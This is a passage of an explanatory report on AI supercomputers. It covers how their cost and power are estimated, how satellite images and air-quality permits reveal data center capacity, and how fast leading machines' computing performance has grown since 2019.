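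The factor of 1.23 accounts for the cost of the network between servers. In NVIDIA's reference design for a large H100 cluster, this network makes up about 19 percent of the total cost. The servers make up the other 81 percent, so the total is the server cost divided by 0.81, or multiplied by 1.23. Another hardware expert put the network's share at 10 to 20 percent for A100 clusters. At 10 percent, the factor would be 1.11 and the cost estimate would fall by about a tenth.

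The factor of 0.85 represents a 15 percent discount for large buyers. Pilz and colleagues chose it because it brought their estimates closest to the costs that owners had reported. It also fits a figure from analysts at Citi, who implied that Microsoft paid 33 percent less than other customers. If half of all chips went to buyers with that discount, the average discount would be about 16 percent.

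The three factors multiply to 1.71. Dividing Colossus 1's \$7 billion by 1.71 and then by 200,000 chips gives a price of about \$20,400 per chip. Pilz and colleagues do not state the price they used. They describe it only as the latest known price from before the machine opened, adjusted to 2025 dollars. With \$20,400 as the starting point, the calculation runs like this:

| Step | Running total for Colossus 1 |
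|---|---|
| 200,000 chips at \$20,400 | \$4.1 billion |
| Complete servers (× 1.64) | \$6.7 billion |
| Network between servers (× 1.23) | \$8.2 billion |
| Discount (× 0.85) | \$7.0 billion |

The cost estimate depends heavily on the chip price used. Epoch AI's table has two clusters of 10,000 H100s, one that the AI company Imbue had in 2023 and one that the AI company Poolside was planning. Their estimated costs are \$330 million and \$470 million, which imply chip prices of about \$19,200 and \$27,400. At Poolside's price, Colossus 1 would have cost \$9.4 billion.

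### Comparing the estimates with reported figures

Some owners report power or cost, and the table compares their figures with calculated ones from Epoch AI's dataset, which uses the lower overhead factor of 1.82. El Capitan is at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, and Alps is at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre.

| Machine | AI chips | Power, calculated | Power, reported | Cost, calculated | Cost, reported |
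|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, September 2024 | 100,000 H100 | 143 MW | 150 MW | \$3.8 billion | none |
| Frontier | 37,632 MI250X | 40 MW | 40 MW | \$970 million | \$620 million |
| El Capitan | 44,544 MI300A | 69 MW | 35 MW | \$1.8 billion | \$610 million |
| JUPITER | 23,536 GH200 | 33 MW | 18 MW | \$1.1 billion | \$290 million |
| Alps | 10,752 GH200 | 15 MW | 12 MW | \$490 million | \$120 million |

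The power formula's estimates are very close to the reported figures for Colossus 1 and Frontier, but almost twice the reported figures for El Capitan and JUPITER. Part of El Capitan's gap is probably due to counting CPUs twice. Its MI300A chips each combine a GPU and a CPU, so their TDP already includes the CPU, and the overhead factor then adds CPUs again. The reason for JUPITER's gap is less clear, but its owner may have reported typical power use instead of the maximum.

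Across all the machines with both reported and calculated power, Pilz and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the two. The formula therefore distinguishes large machines from small ones well. The correlation doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because it would be perfect even if every estimate were double the true value.

The comparison also covers few machines, because owners reported power for only 15 percent of the systems. Some of their figures cover only the computing equipment, while others include cooling. Some of the "reported" values are also partly estimates, because the Top500 lists average power during a benchmark test and the researchers multiplied those figures by 1.5 to approximate the maximum, then by the PUE.

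The cost estimates are much less accurate. Pilz and colleagues expect the true cost to be within about a factor of three of their estimate in 90 percent of cases. For Colossus 1, that range would be about \$2.3 billion to \$21 billion. Even this range may be too narrow for public machines, since the calculated costs of JUPITER and Alps are about four times the reported ones. For JUPITER, the gap would be larger if both figures covered the same items, because the reported cost includes maintenance and the formula leaves it out.

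### Private discounts

Discounts are a likely reason for these gaps. Government laboratories often pay far less than list price, and one trade publication reported that Oak Ridge got nearly 50 percent off the GPUs for Summit. Companies negotiate in private, so outsiders can't tell how much xAI or Meta saved. The 15 percent discount is based partly on reported costs, which come mostly from public machines. Epoch AI has reported costs for only 28 of the 482 machines in a later version of the dataset.

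An error that is the same for every machine does not affect the growth rate, but discounts can distort it because the leading machines were mostly public in 2019 and now belong to companies. For some of the public machines, the researchers could use reported costs, which reflected large discounts, but they mostly had to use the formula for the company machines.

Pilz and colleagues put Summit's cost at about \$200 million, which makes Colossus 1 about 35 times as expensive. A V100 sold for about \$11,500 in 2018, and at that price the formula gives Summit a cost of about \$540 million, making Colossus 1 only 13 times as expensive. The lower estimate would make the published cost growth look faster than it was, but the distortion is probably smaller than in this comparison because the published rate uses many machines.

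### Chips without a public price

The cost formula needs a chip price, but some of the most important chips, including Google's TPUs, have never had one because Google used them itself or rented them out rather than selling them. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* combines a low and a high figure for each TPU. The low figure is what the chip might cost to make, scaled from the estimated manufacturing cost of an H100 system, and the high figure is the price of a GPU with the same performance.

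For the fourth-generation TPU, these figures are about \$2,200 and \$12,100. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about \$5,200. This is a reasonable compromise, but the two figures differ more than fivefold, so the true cost to Google could be far from it. The calculation then applies the server and network factors from NVIDIA's machines, although Google designs its own servers and networks.

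Amazon's Trainium2 chips cause a similar problem. Epoch AI's table lists the New Carlisle machine with the 400,000 chips Amazon had planned, but has no cost estimate for it. The power formula can fail in the same way, since Pilz and colleagues could not find a TDP for some Chinese chips or for Google's TPU v5p. At sites like Google's Papillion campus, where even the number of chips is unknown, outsiders have to start from the buildings and their cooling equipment.

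## What do satellite images and permits reveal?

When a company keeps its chip count secret, outsiders can still estimate the size of its data center, because the equipment that cools the chips usually stands outdoors. Researchers estimate power from the cooling equipment and then work out how many chips that power could supply, whereas the chip-count formulas start with the number of chips. Epoch AI opened a database based on this method in November 2025 with 13 American sites, and a year later it covered 99 sites in several countries.

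The database's boundaries are also looser than those in the campus definition of an AI supercomputer. Epoch AI groups buildings that share an owner or operator and are usually less than 10 kilometers apart, even if no network connects them.

### Finding a site

Most leads come from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. Some sites turn up by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus campus in an Ohio business park, Epoch AI's researchers came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

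A lead often gives only a city or county, so the researchers have to search satellite images of the area. For instance, they learned from press reports that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. They looked for freshly cleared land there and recognized buildings like the ones Amazon had built in Indiana.

Warehouses and factories can look similar from above, but data centers have three kinds of equipment that together set them apart:

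- Cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top, around the building or on its roof.
- Backup generators, usually diesel, are smaller boxes without fans, in a regular row along the building.
- A substation, which connects the site to the grid, looks like a gray slab with transformers and cables. In China and in hot countries it may be indoors.

A large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' guide *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. An imagery analyst who also worked on Epoch AI's database wrote the guide.

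### Dating the construction

Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images often enough to show when builders clear the land and put on the roof, but their resolution is only about ten meters per pixel. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires a resolution of 30 centimeters per pixel or better, and recent images that sharp can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars each.

The date when the chips start running is much harder to find, because the last months of work happen indoors. Epoch AI dated the start of operations in the first building at Stargate Abilene to late September 2025. An image showed cars parked neatly beside it, while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded the second building. Crusoe, the developer, also announced that month that the first phase was live. For the second building, Epoch AI used a completion date of 24 December from a Texas regulatory filing,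 and later images supported that date.

The third and fourth buildings at Abilene looked complete on 24 March 2026, but on 22 April Oracle wrote that 200 megawatts were operating there, enough for only two buildings. Epoch AI therefore put their start in late May. Without Oracle's post, its estimate could easily have been two months too early. The delay was longer at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, where the first building's cooling units and generators looked complete from above in September 2025, but the building began operating the following April.

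Companies can also announce progress too early. The developer Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. In an image from 3 April, much of the building still lacked foundations, and the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August. The Federation of American Scientists says Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". But the company also moved its target opening from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026, and the new date is for what it calls the initial phase.

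### Reading the permits

American data centers normally need an air-quality permit because their diesel generators pollute. The permit documents often list every generator. Operators often install enough generators to run the whole site in a blackout, so the combined capacity is a clue to the site's peak power. This method works less well for the largest new sites, many of which lack full backup. Applications may also include blueprints, an address and the number of planned buildings.

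A data center's permit can be hard to find because it may be under an unfamiliar name. The permit for Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, is in the name of Westwood Solutions LLC. It appears in *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), a draft from NDEE, the state's environmental regulator.

Permits also cover plans that may change. Nebraska's 2023 construction permit allowed 176 large generators at the Omaha site, but the 2025 draft covers only the 81 that Google had installed. In March 2026, Mississippi's regulator issued a permit for 41 permanent generators, with about 1.2 gigawatts of capacity, at the gas plant that powers Colossus 2. In mid-May, the data center tracker Cleanview counted about 59 turbines there in satellite images, with roughly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity, but none of them were the permitted units.

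### From cooling units to megawatts

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so cooling capacity limits how much power they can use. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, said in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the team starts with power because it can use that figure to estimate both computing capacity and cost.

Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model to them. The model predicts a unit's capacity from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it covers. Two formulas then give the power:

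IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead exists because the equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting, so cooling capacity lies between IT power and facility power. Unless it has better evidence for a site, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else.

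The Omaha site is Epoch AI's example of how accurate the model can be. Each building has seven cooling towers, which cool water by evaporating some of it, and each tower has two fans 5.5 meters across. The model's output is 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The permit gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, and a standard industry conversion turns this into heat:

- At 3 gallons per minute per "cooling tower ton", the flow equals 48,160 tons.
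- At 4,396 watts per ton, that is 211.7 megawatts.

The two values differ by less than 1 percent. However, Epoch AI gives 210.5 megawatts as the output of seven towers, while NDEE gives 144,480 gallons as the total for 14 towers in two buildings. Seven towers would have half that flow, which corresponds to about 106 megawatts of cooling.

The most likely explanation is that the model's output also covers both buildings, while the example describes only one. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 79 megawatts of IT power per building, or 158 for two. If seven towers provided 210.5 megawatts, a single building could support at least 175 megawatts of IT power, even with a cooling overhead of 1.2.

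So the match probably holds, but for two buildings. The test is also slightly easier than it looks, because the industry conversion assumes the water cools by about 5.6 °C in the tower, and a different temperature drop would make the true capacity higher or lower.

Even for two buildings, 210.5 megawatts of cooling is more than 158 megawatts of IT power should need. Spare towers would account for the difference. At another site with seven towers and 79 megawatts per building, Epoch AI judged that two buildings were running close to full capacity when vapor was rising from five towers at each.

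The generators provide a separate check on the power estimate. At full load, Omaha's 81 large engines burn enough fuel to release about 590 megawatts of heat. If they turn 40 percent of it into electricity, which is typical for large diesels, they can supply about 236 megawatts. That is about a quarter more than the two buildings' facility power of 158 × 1.2, or 190 megawatts.

### From megawatts to chips

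With an estimate of IT power, the number of chips follows from how much power each one needs:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

For a GB200 server, the two overheads, for the rest of the server and for equipment outside it, multiply to 1.74. Each GPU is rated at 1,200 watts, so it needs about 2.09 kilowatts with overheads included. Each building at Abilene has 103 megawatts of IT power, enough for about 49,300 GPUs, which is close to the 50,000 that Epoch AI expected in the first building. Each GPU is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so the building has roughly 125,000 H100-equivalents, compared with the 127,000 that Epoch AI lists.

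The chip type at Abilene is known because the companies named it. Elsewhere, Epoch AI infers the type from its estimates of who bought which chips, and assumes that chips start work about three months after their sale. For example, it assigns a mixture of sixth- and seventh-generation TPUs to a Google building that opened in early 2026. This reasoning could be circular, since Epoch AI's figures for xAI's and Amazon's purchases come partly from its own analysis of their data centers. It tries to avoid this by using only purchase data that have independent sources.

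The assumed chip makes an enormous difference to the result. Epoch AI gives all five existing and planned buildings at Omaha the same IT power:

| Omaha building | Start of operation | IT power | H100-equivalents added (8-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 304,000 |
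| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 401,000 |

The fifth building would have ten times the computing capacity of the first on the same power, entirely because of the newer chips that Epoch AI expects Google to install. If Google put older chips in a new building, or replaced the chips in an old one, satellite images would show little or no sign of it.

### Checks against other evidence

Epoch AI had six sources for Abilene's power, including company reports and estimates based on the cooling equipment and the chips. The figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts of facility power per building, and Epoch AI chose 147 megawatts as the most consistent value.

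Oracle told investors in September 2026 that the first six buildings represented 618 megawatts, or 103 megawatts each. At a peak PUE of 1.4, that is 144 megawatts of facility power per building. This confirms the lower end of the range, but it was not a blind test of the cooling model, because Crusoe had already reported 103 megawatts per building.

Colossus 2 was a better test, because analysts counted its cooling units long before SpaceX disclosed any figures. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found 119 air-cooled chillers in August 2025 and estimated their capacity at roughly 200 megawatts. Epoch AI counted 121 in September and reached the same estimate. SpaceX later reported in a filing that the first group of chips had about 210 megawatts of "compute power". Epoch AI takes this to mean the GPU servers alone, which would make total IT power 239 megawatts. The cooling estimate was about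 16 percent too low if Epoch AI is right, and about 5 percent too low if SpaceX's figure covers all IT equipment.

The same method cast doubt on Elon Musk's announcement in January 2026 that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images suggested only 350 megawatts of cooling. By mid-June, the cooling equipment could support about 850 megawatts of IT power and the turbines about 900, both slightly below the 946 megawatts that Epoch AI derived from SpaceX's filing.

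The method's worst known error was at Fairwater Wisconsin. The researchers mistook its large fans for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which they recognized as impossible for a building of that size. The fans belonged to air-cooled condensers, which blow air over closed coils and remove much less heat per fan because no water evaporates. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now estimates the first building's IT power at 369 megawatts, about a quarter of the mistaken figure. It doesn't list the cooling model among its evidence for this estimate.

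Even the corrected figure is in dispute. SynMax's *Thermal Confirms Load at Microsoft's Fairwater MKE04* (2026), from a company that sells data center tracking, lists the first facility's two halls at 72 and 42 megawatts, or 114 in total. At Abilene's power per GPU, that would supply about 55,000 GPUs, while Epoch AI's figure would supply about 177,000. SynMax does not explain how it got these capacities, and they may cover only part of the load. Epoch AI's figure is more than three times as large, a difference far outside its stated margin, so either one of the figures is badly wrong or the two measure different things.

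Trackers also disagree about which sites are ahead. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* noted that Epoch AI expected Amazon's New Carlisle site to be the first to reach one gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

### How accurate are the estimates?

According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, IT power estimates are accurate to within a factor of 1.4 about 80 percent of the time. For a site estimated at 400 megawatts, the true value would usually be between about 290 and 560 megawatts. Estimates of computing capacity at record-holding sites have a smaller margin of error, a factor of 1.3, presumably because those sites attract more disclosures and attention.

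The cooling model on its own could be less accurate. Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity may be twice or half the prediction, depending on how the operator runs it. Where Epoch AI could compare the model's estimates with other values, the estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of those values. But Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on the same values, after larger errors at first, so estimates for new sites may be less accurate.

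In a more pessimistic outside assessment from late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because the type, number and power consumption of the chips are hard to determine from them. The Federation of American Scientists replied that images can still verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity. It cited Colossus 1, where Epoch AI's estimates ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts and the published capacity was 300 megawatts. Results since then support the Federation's view on power, but Heim and Pilz's objection about chips still holds wherever companies disclose nothing.

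Forecasts from permits and construction progress are less reliable than estimates of what already exists. At the database's launch, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to pass one gigawatt of facility power in February 2026 and Abilene in July. By its later estimates, Colossus 2 reached that level by mid-June and Abilene around the start of November. The forecast for Fairwater Wisconsin's first phase was off by only about a month, with March instead of April.

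### What stays hidden

The cooling model does not work for some large buildings because they have no obvious fans outside. Amazon's standard data center is one example, and it can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building.

Small sites are easy to miss, and there are so many that a systematic search is difficult. Many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a lot of computing capacity. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a paper on verifying international AI agreements, estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts. It cites an estimate by Pilz and Heim that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide exceed that level. The United States also has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some of which draw far more than 10 megawatts. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents draws only about one megawatt,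 as do large hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses.

Satellite images cannot show who uses a data center. Rental terms are often secret, so even when a site's size is known exactly, it may be unclear who uses it or what share each user has.

Visible equipment also indicates a site's capacity, but the site may use much less. Thermal images can help estimate actual use. SynMax flew a thermal drone over Fairwater Wisconsin on 20 August 2026, two months after Microsoft had declared the first facility fully operational. Parts of one hall's cooling array were warm and others were close to the air temperature, which SynMax interpreted as partial or rising load. The other hall gave no clear signal because its cooling units are on its sides, hidden from an overhead camera. Satellites may eventually make some of these measurements. HotSat-2, a thermal satellite that SatVu launched in March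 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 meters, probably enough to distinguish the heat of individual buildings.

Satellites can also detect a data center's exhaust gases. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) used TEMPO, a NASA satellite instrument that scans the United States every hour, to measure pollution from the gas turbines that power Colossus 2. Such measurements can show that turbines are running, but each pixel covers 2 by 4.5 kilometers, and the method won't work for a data center that runs on grid power.

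*How to Catch a GPU* suggests combining satellite images with measurements of power draw, since a data center disguised as an ordinary building may still use an unusual amount of electricity. The Federation of American Scientists describes automatic detection from images alone as mainly conceptual, because it would need a large collection of training images and a reliable way to tell data centers from other industrial buildings.

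## How fast has computing performance grown, and what drove it?

Between January 2019 and March 2025, the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, doubling every nine months. More chips and faster chips contributed about equally. Since August 2024, the record for a single site has grown faster, by a factor of about 3.3 a year. But leading company machines were already growing almost that fast before then, so it is doubtful that growth has really sped up.

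### The trend among the top ten

Pilz and colleagues fitted an exponential trend to the 16-bit performance of the 57 machines that were in the world's top ten when they opened. They estimate that performance grew by a factor of 2.54 per year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.35 to 2.74.

The performance of the record-holding system grew much more slowly than that of the leading group as a whole. It rose 57-fold from Summit to Colossus 1, or 1.9 times a year, while the group's rate of 2.54 times a year would have produced a more than 300-fold increase. The rates differ because Summit was far above the trend line, while most of the large machines that opened in the next few years were much closer to it.

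### More chips and faster chips

The number of chips in the leading machines grew by a factor of 1.60 a year (90 percent interval 1.45 to 1.78), and so did the performance of each chip (1.49 to 1.71). Multiplying the two gives a factor of 2.56 a year, almost exactly the growth in total performance.

Chip performance rose in steps as owners adopted new generations of NVIDIA chips. The V100 made up more than 90 percent of the installed performance in the dataset between 2019 and 2021. The A100 was the most common chip by 2023, and the H100 made up more than half of the installed performance by July 2024. At 16 bits, the V100, A100 and H100 can reach about 125, 312 and 989 teraFLOP/s, respectively. NVIDIA introduced the V100's design in 2017 and the H100's in 2022, so the speed of the best chip grew by a factor of about 1.5 per year on average.

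Earlier studies had found slower progress in AI chips generally, with 16-bit performance growing by a factor of about 1.38 a year. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the leading machines improved faster because they mostly use the best chips available. But newer data show that the best chips improved only slightly faster than chips overall. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 GPUs released since 2007. 16-bit performance grew by a factor of 1.62 a year across all of these GPUs and 1.69 for the best one of each year.

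Del Sozzo and colleagues think the earlier studies underestimated growth because of the chips and circuits they included. Some gave a lot of weight to desktop cards and other rarely used devices. Some also tracked tensor cores separately from the older circuits they replaced in AI work, which hid much of the gain.

The newer rates include a gain that NVIDIA can't easily repeat. Its GPUs had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used 32-bit speed for those years. Adding 16-bit circuits in 2016 and tensor cores in 2017 then raised performance roughly tenfold. From the V100 of 2017 to the B200 of 2024, growth was closer to 1.5 times a year.

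Even that rate depends on what counts as one chip. The B200 is a single GPU made of two pieces of silicon, while the H100 has one. Each piece of a B200 is only about 1.25 times as fast as an H100. "Huang's law", a popular claim about the pace of NVIDIA's progress, gives a much higher rate because it also counts the move from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that counting that change nearly doubles the apparent growth.

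### A check from Google's machines

The dataset behind the 2.5-fold rate contains less than 4 percent of Google's TPUs, so Google's own figures are a useful check. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes five generations of pods, the groups of TPUs that Google connects through its own chip-to-chip network.

| Year | TPU generation | Chips per pod | 16-bit teraFLOP/s per chip | 16-bit exaFLOP/s per pod |
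|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | v2 | 256 | 46 | 0.01 |
| 2018 | v3 | 1,024 | 123 | 0.13 |
| 2021 | v4 | 4,096 | 275 | 1.1 |
| 2023 | v5p | 8,960 | 459 | 4.1 |
| 2025 | Ironwood | 9,216 | 2,307 | 21.3 |

Over eight years, the number of chips in a pod rose 36-fold and the performance of each chip rose 50-fold. The number of chips therefore grew 1.57 times a year and the performance of each chip 1.63 times, so the pod's total performance grew 2.55 times a year, very close to the result for the top ten.

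The close match is partly luck, because a pod is not a whole campus. The balance between the two factors changed a lot over time. Until 2023, pods gained performance mostly from added chips, but Ironwood's pod has only 3 percent more chips than its predecessor's, and each chip is five times as fast.

Jouppi and colleagues report a 3,600-fold increase because they compare the first pod's 16-bit speed with the latest pod's 8-bit speed. They describe this as growth of nearly 100 percent a year, which must be a mistake, because doubling every year for eight years gives only a 256-fold increase. A 3,600-fold increase over eight years requires growth of about 178 percent a year.

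Peak performance has grown faster than the chips' ability to move data. The 16-bit performance of Google's TPUs rose 50-fold per chip, while the speed at which each chip reads its memory rose only about tenfold. Network capacity between the two halves of a TPU pod rose by less than 10 percent per chip. NVIDIA's chips follow a similar pattern. From one year's best GPU to the next, memory speed grew by a factor of 1.30 a year and 16-bit performance by a factor of 1.69. Work that needs a lot of data for each calculation has therefore sped up less than peak performance suggests.

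### Companies and public laboratories

The performance of the leading company machines grew by a factor of 2.7 a year (90 percent interval 2.5 to 2.9), while that of government and university machines grew by a factor of 1.9 (1.6 to 2.2). If the two groups had been growing at the same rate, a difference this large would have appeared by chance only about 2 percent of the time. By March 2025, the largest known public-sector machine, El Capitan, had 22 percent of the performance of Colossus 1.

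The performance of companies' leading machines grew faster than that of public ones because companies added chips faster. Measured at each machine's fastest precision of 32, 16 or 8 bits, performance per chip grew by a factor of 1.65 a year for companies and 1.75 for public owners. But the number of chips in leading machines grew by a factor of 1.83 a year for companies and only 1.11 for public owners. The interval for the public figure, 0.89 to 1.38, includes 1, which would mean no growth.

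Pilz and colleagues attribute the growth in company machines mainly to investment. In the early 2020s, products such as GPT-3 and GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, showed that large models could earn money. This attracted investment, which paid for larger machines and more capable models, which attracted more users and investment. The trend data can't prove this explanation, but the explanation fits the difference in chip counts well, because faster chips were available to both groups while only companies had rapidly growing budgets.

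### Why the Top500 shows slower growth

A 2024 analysis of the Top500 by Benhari and colleagues found that the top machine's performance grew by a factor of 1.45 a year from 1994 to 2023. (Pilz and colleagues, who use the analysis for comparison, give 2.35 in a footnote, but the doubling time of 1.87 years beside it works out to 1.45.) Over five years, performance grows about 6-fold at that rate, compared with about 106-fold at 2.54 times a year.

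Much of the difference arises because the Top500 tests 64-bit arithmetic, while chip designers have concentrated on shorter numbers. The 64-bit speed of NVIDIA's best GPUs grew by a factor of only 1.41 a year and has fallen since the H100 of 2022. By 2025, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues, AMD's best GPU was 63 times as fast as NVIDIA's at 64 bits, although the two were nearly equal at 16 bits. A company that replaced its H100s with the same number of NVIDIA's newest chips would train models faster but could fall in the Top500 ranking.

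Many machines on the list also have no GPUs or other accelerators. *TX-Digital Twin* (2026) reports that 237 of the 500 used them in 2025, up from 194 a year earlier. The rest rely on ordinary processors, which have improved more slowly for AI work.

Another reason is that government projects with slowly growing budgets shaped the Top500 for most of its history. Many of the companies that now spend the most don't enter their machines. Entry is voluntary, and running the benchmark occupies a machine that could be earning money. Chinese owners stopped submitting new machines in 2022, probably to avoid attention from American regulators.

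The comparison also compares the top machine on one list with the top ten on another, over different years. The performance of the largest known AI supercomputer grew only about sevenfold between June 2019, when it was Summit, and June 2024, when it was Meta's Llama 3 cluster. That is 1.5 times a year, almost the same as the long-run rate of the Top500, even though AI performance is measured at 16-bit precision. Government machines held the record for most of those five years. Company machines were growing much faster but had started well below the record.

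### How missing machines could distort the trend

The confidence interval of 2.35 to 2.74 reflects how widely the known machines scatter around the trend line, but doesn't account for machines the researchers never found. Their dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and the coverage was uneven. It included 20 to 37 percent of all H100s and 8 to 16 percent of all A100s, but only about 5 percent of the H100s that Google reportedly owned and none of Apple's.

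Low coverage doesn't necessarily make the estimated growth rate wrong. If the researchers missed a similar share of large machines every year, the trend line could be too low but still have roughly the right slope. The slope would be wrong if they missed a larger share in some years than in others.

Pilz and colleagues left the unusually large machines of 2017 and 2018 out of the regression because their data from that period were too sparse. They used these machines only to decide which later ones made the top ten. Including them would probably have lowered the estimated growth rate.

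Other early machines may be missing entirely. Including any large ones would push some smaller machines from 2019 and 2020 out of the top ten. The trend line would then start higher and rise more slowly, so gaps in the early data probably make the published growth rate too high.

Gaps in the later data have the opposite effect, because adding the large sites that are missing would raise the end of the trend line and make it steeper. Google's Papillion site and Microsoft's Project Osmium, for example, would each have ranked near the top of the list at the time, but Epoch AI estimated their sizes only later.

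It isn't clear which effect is larger. The true growth rate could easily be outside the published interval, though the close match with Google's pods is some evidence that the estimate isn't far off.

Errors in the starting dates matter less. For most machines, Pilz and colleagues used the date of the first report that the machine existed, which they expect to be a few weeks to a few months late. A similar delay for every machine would shift the trend line to the right without changing its slope.

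### The record since August 2024

In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated the growth of the record for a single site, using its newer database of data centers. It found that the record had grown 3.3 times a year since August 2024, doubling about every seven months. The trend line runs from Papillion's 80,000 H100-equivalents to the 760,000 that Epoch AI then attributed to Meta's Prometheus in May 2026. It is based on only nine record dates. (The accompanying text says ten, but the nine in the table reproduce the published rate.)

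A new fit gives a slightly higher growth rate of about 3.5 times a year. It excludes Prometheus, whose two records were dropped in revision, and includes Colossus 2 up to November 2026.

The rate is still very uncertain. Epoch AI ran 1,000 simulations, randomly varying the sites' capacities and opening dates within the errors it expects and recalculating the trend each time. The middle 90 percent of results ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year, which includes the earlier rate of 2.5. Epoch AI calls this an illustrative range, not a true confidence interval.

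The simulations also assume that the database isn't missing a record-holder. Epoch AI mostly limits the database to sites that started operating in 2024 or later, and has concentrated on the United States. An older campus could therefore have been larger than Papillion in August 2024. If one had 160,000 H100-equivalents at that time, growth from then to November 2026 would average about 2.6 times a year instead of 3.6. A missing site in the middle of the period would matter much less, because later records would soon have overtaken it.

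Epoch AI estimates that the database included 26 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of March 2026 and 46 percent on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent for the December figure. Because coverage rose so quickly, growth in the database's total capacity would greatly overstate growth in the world's. The record series is less affected because Epoch AI looked for the largest sites first.

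### Has growth sped up?

The rates of 2.5 and 3.3 times a year measure different things, so the increase doesn't show that growth accelerated. The earlier rate covers the 16-bit performance of the top ten machines across all owners, while the later one covers the 8-bit performance of only the largest site. In the table below, the rates for groups of machines come from Pilz and colleagues, and the rate for the record site comes from Epoch AI. The rate for the largest known machine is the average growth rate from Summit to Meta's cluster.

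| Machines | Period | Precision | Growth per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten, all owners | January 2019 – March 2025 | 16-bit | 2.5× | 2.4–2.7× |
| Leading company machines | January 2019 – March 2025 | 16-bit | 2.7× | 2.5–2.9× |
| Leading company machines | July 2021 – March 2025 | 8-bit | 3.2× | 2.8–3.6× |
| Largest known machine | June 2019 – June 2024 | 16-bit | 1.5× | not estimated |
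| Record site | August 2024 – May 2026 | 8-bit | 3.3× | 2.3–5.1× (simulated) |

The fairest comparison is with the 8-bit performance of the leading company-owned machines, because companies have owned all the record sites since August 2024. That performance was already growing by a factor of 3.2 a year before March 2025, which is almost the same as the later rate. The two periods overlap by about seven months, but most of the earlier one came before Colossus 1.

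The choice of precision has little effect on the record series. It matters more for the earlier machines, many of which had chips that ran no faster with 8-bit numbers. The 8-bit rate for companies also covers a shorter and more recent period than the 16-bit rate, so some of the difference between 2.7 and 3.2 could be a real acceleration that began around 2021.

The relative contributions of more chips and faster chips have also changed little. Colossus 1 opened with 100,000 H100s in September 2024, and Colossus 2 had about 580,000 GPUs in November 2026, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. Between the two, the number of chips grew by a factor of 2.2 a year and the performance of each chip by 1.5. For the leading company machines up to March 2025, the corresponding factors, based on 8-bit performance, were 2.1 and 1.5.

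The share of growth that came from more chips rather than faster ones depends on which machines are compared. Amazon's New Carlisle site held the record in March 2026 with about 1.1 million Trainium2 chips, each slower than an H100, so all of the growth from Colossus 1 to New Carlisle came from the number of chips.

Growth in the performance record has clearly sped up if the comparison goes back to 2019. The record grew by a factor of 1.5 a year as it passed from Summit to Meta's Llama 3 cluster, and by a factor of more than 3 a year after August 2024. This is mostly because company machines replaced government ones at the top, and the performance of company machines had been growing quickly for years before they took the record.

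Colossus 2 was also much larger than the earlier trend suggested. Growth of 2.54 times a year from Colossus 1's size in March 2025 would have reached about 640,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026, and growth at the 8-bit rate for company machines would have reached about 850,000. Colossus 2 had 1.112 million that month. A single machine can easily be that far from a trend, as Summit was in the other period.

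Growth may soon look slower again. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. If the record stayed at its November 2026 level until the end of September 2027, its average growth since August 2024 would fall to about 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI expected the record to return to the faster trend around the start of 2028, when it projected that two much larger sites would be complete: QTS's campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana.

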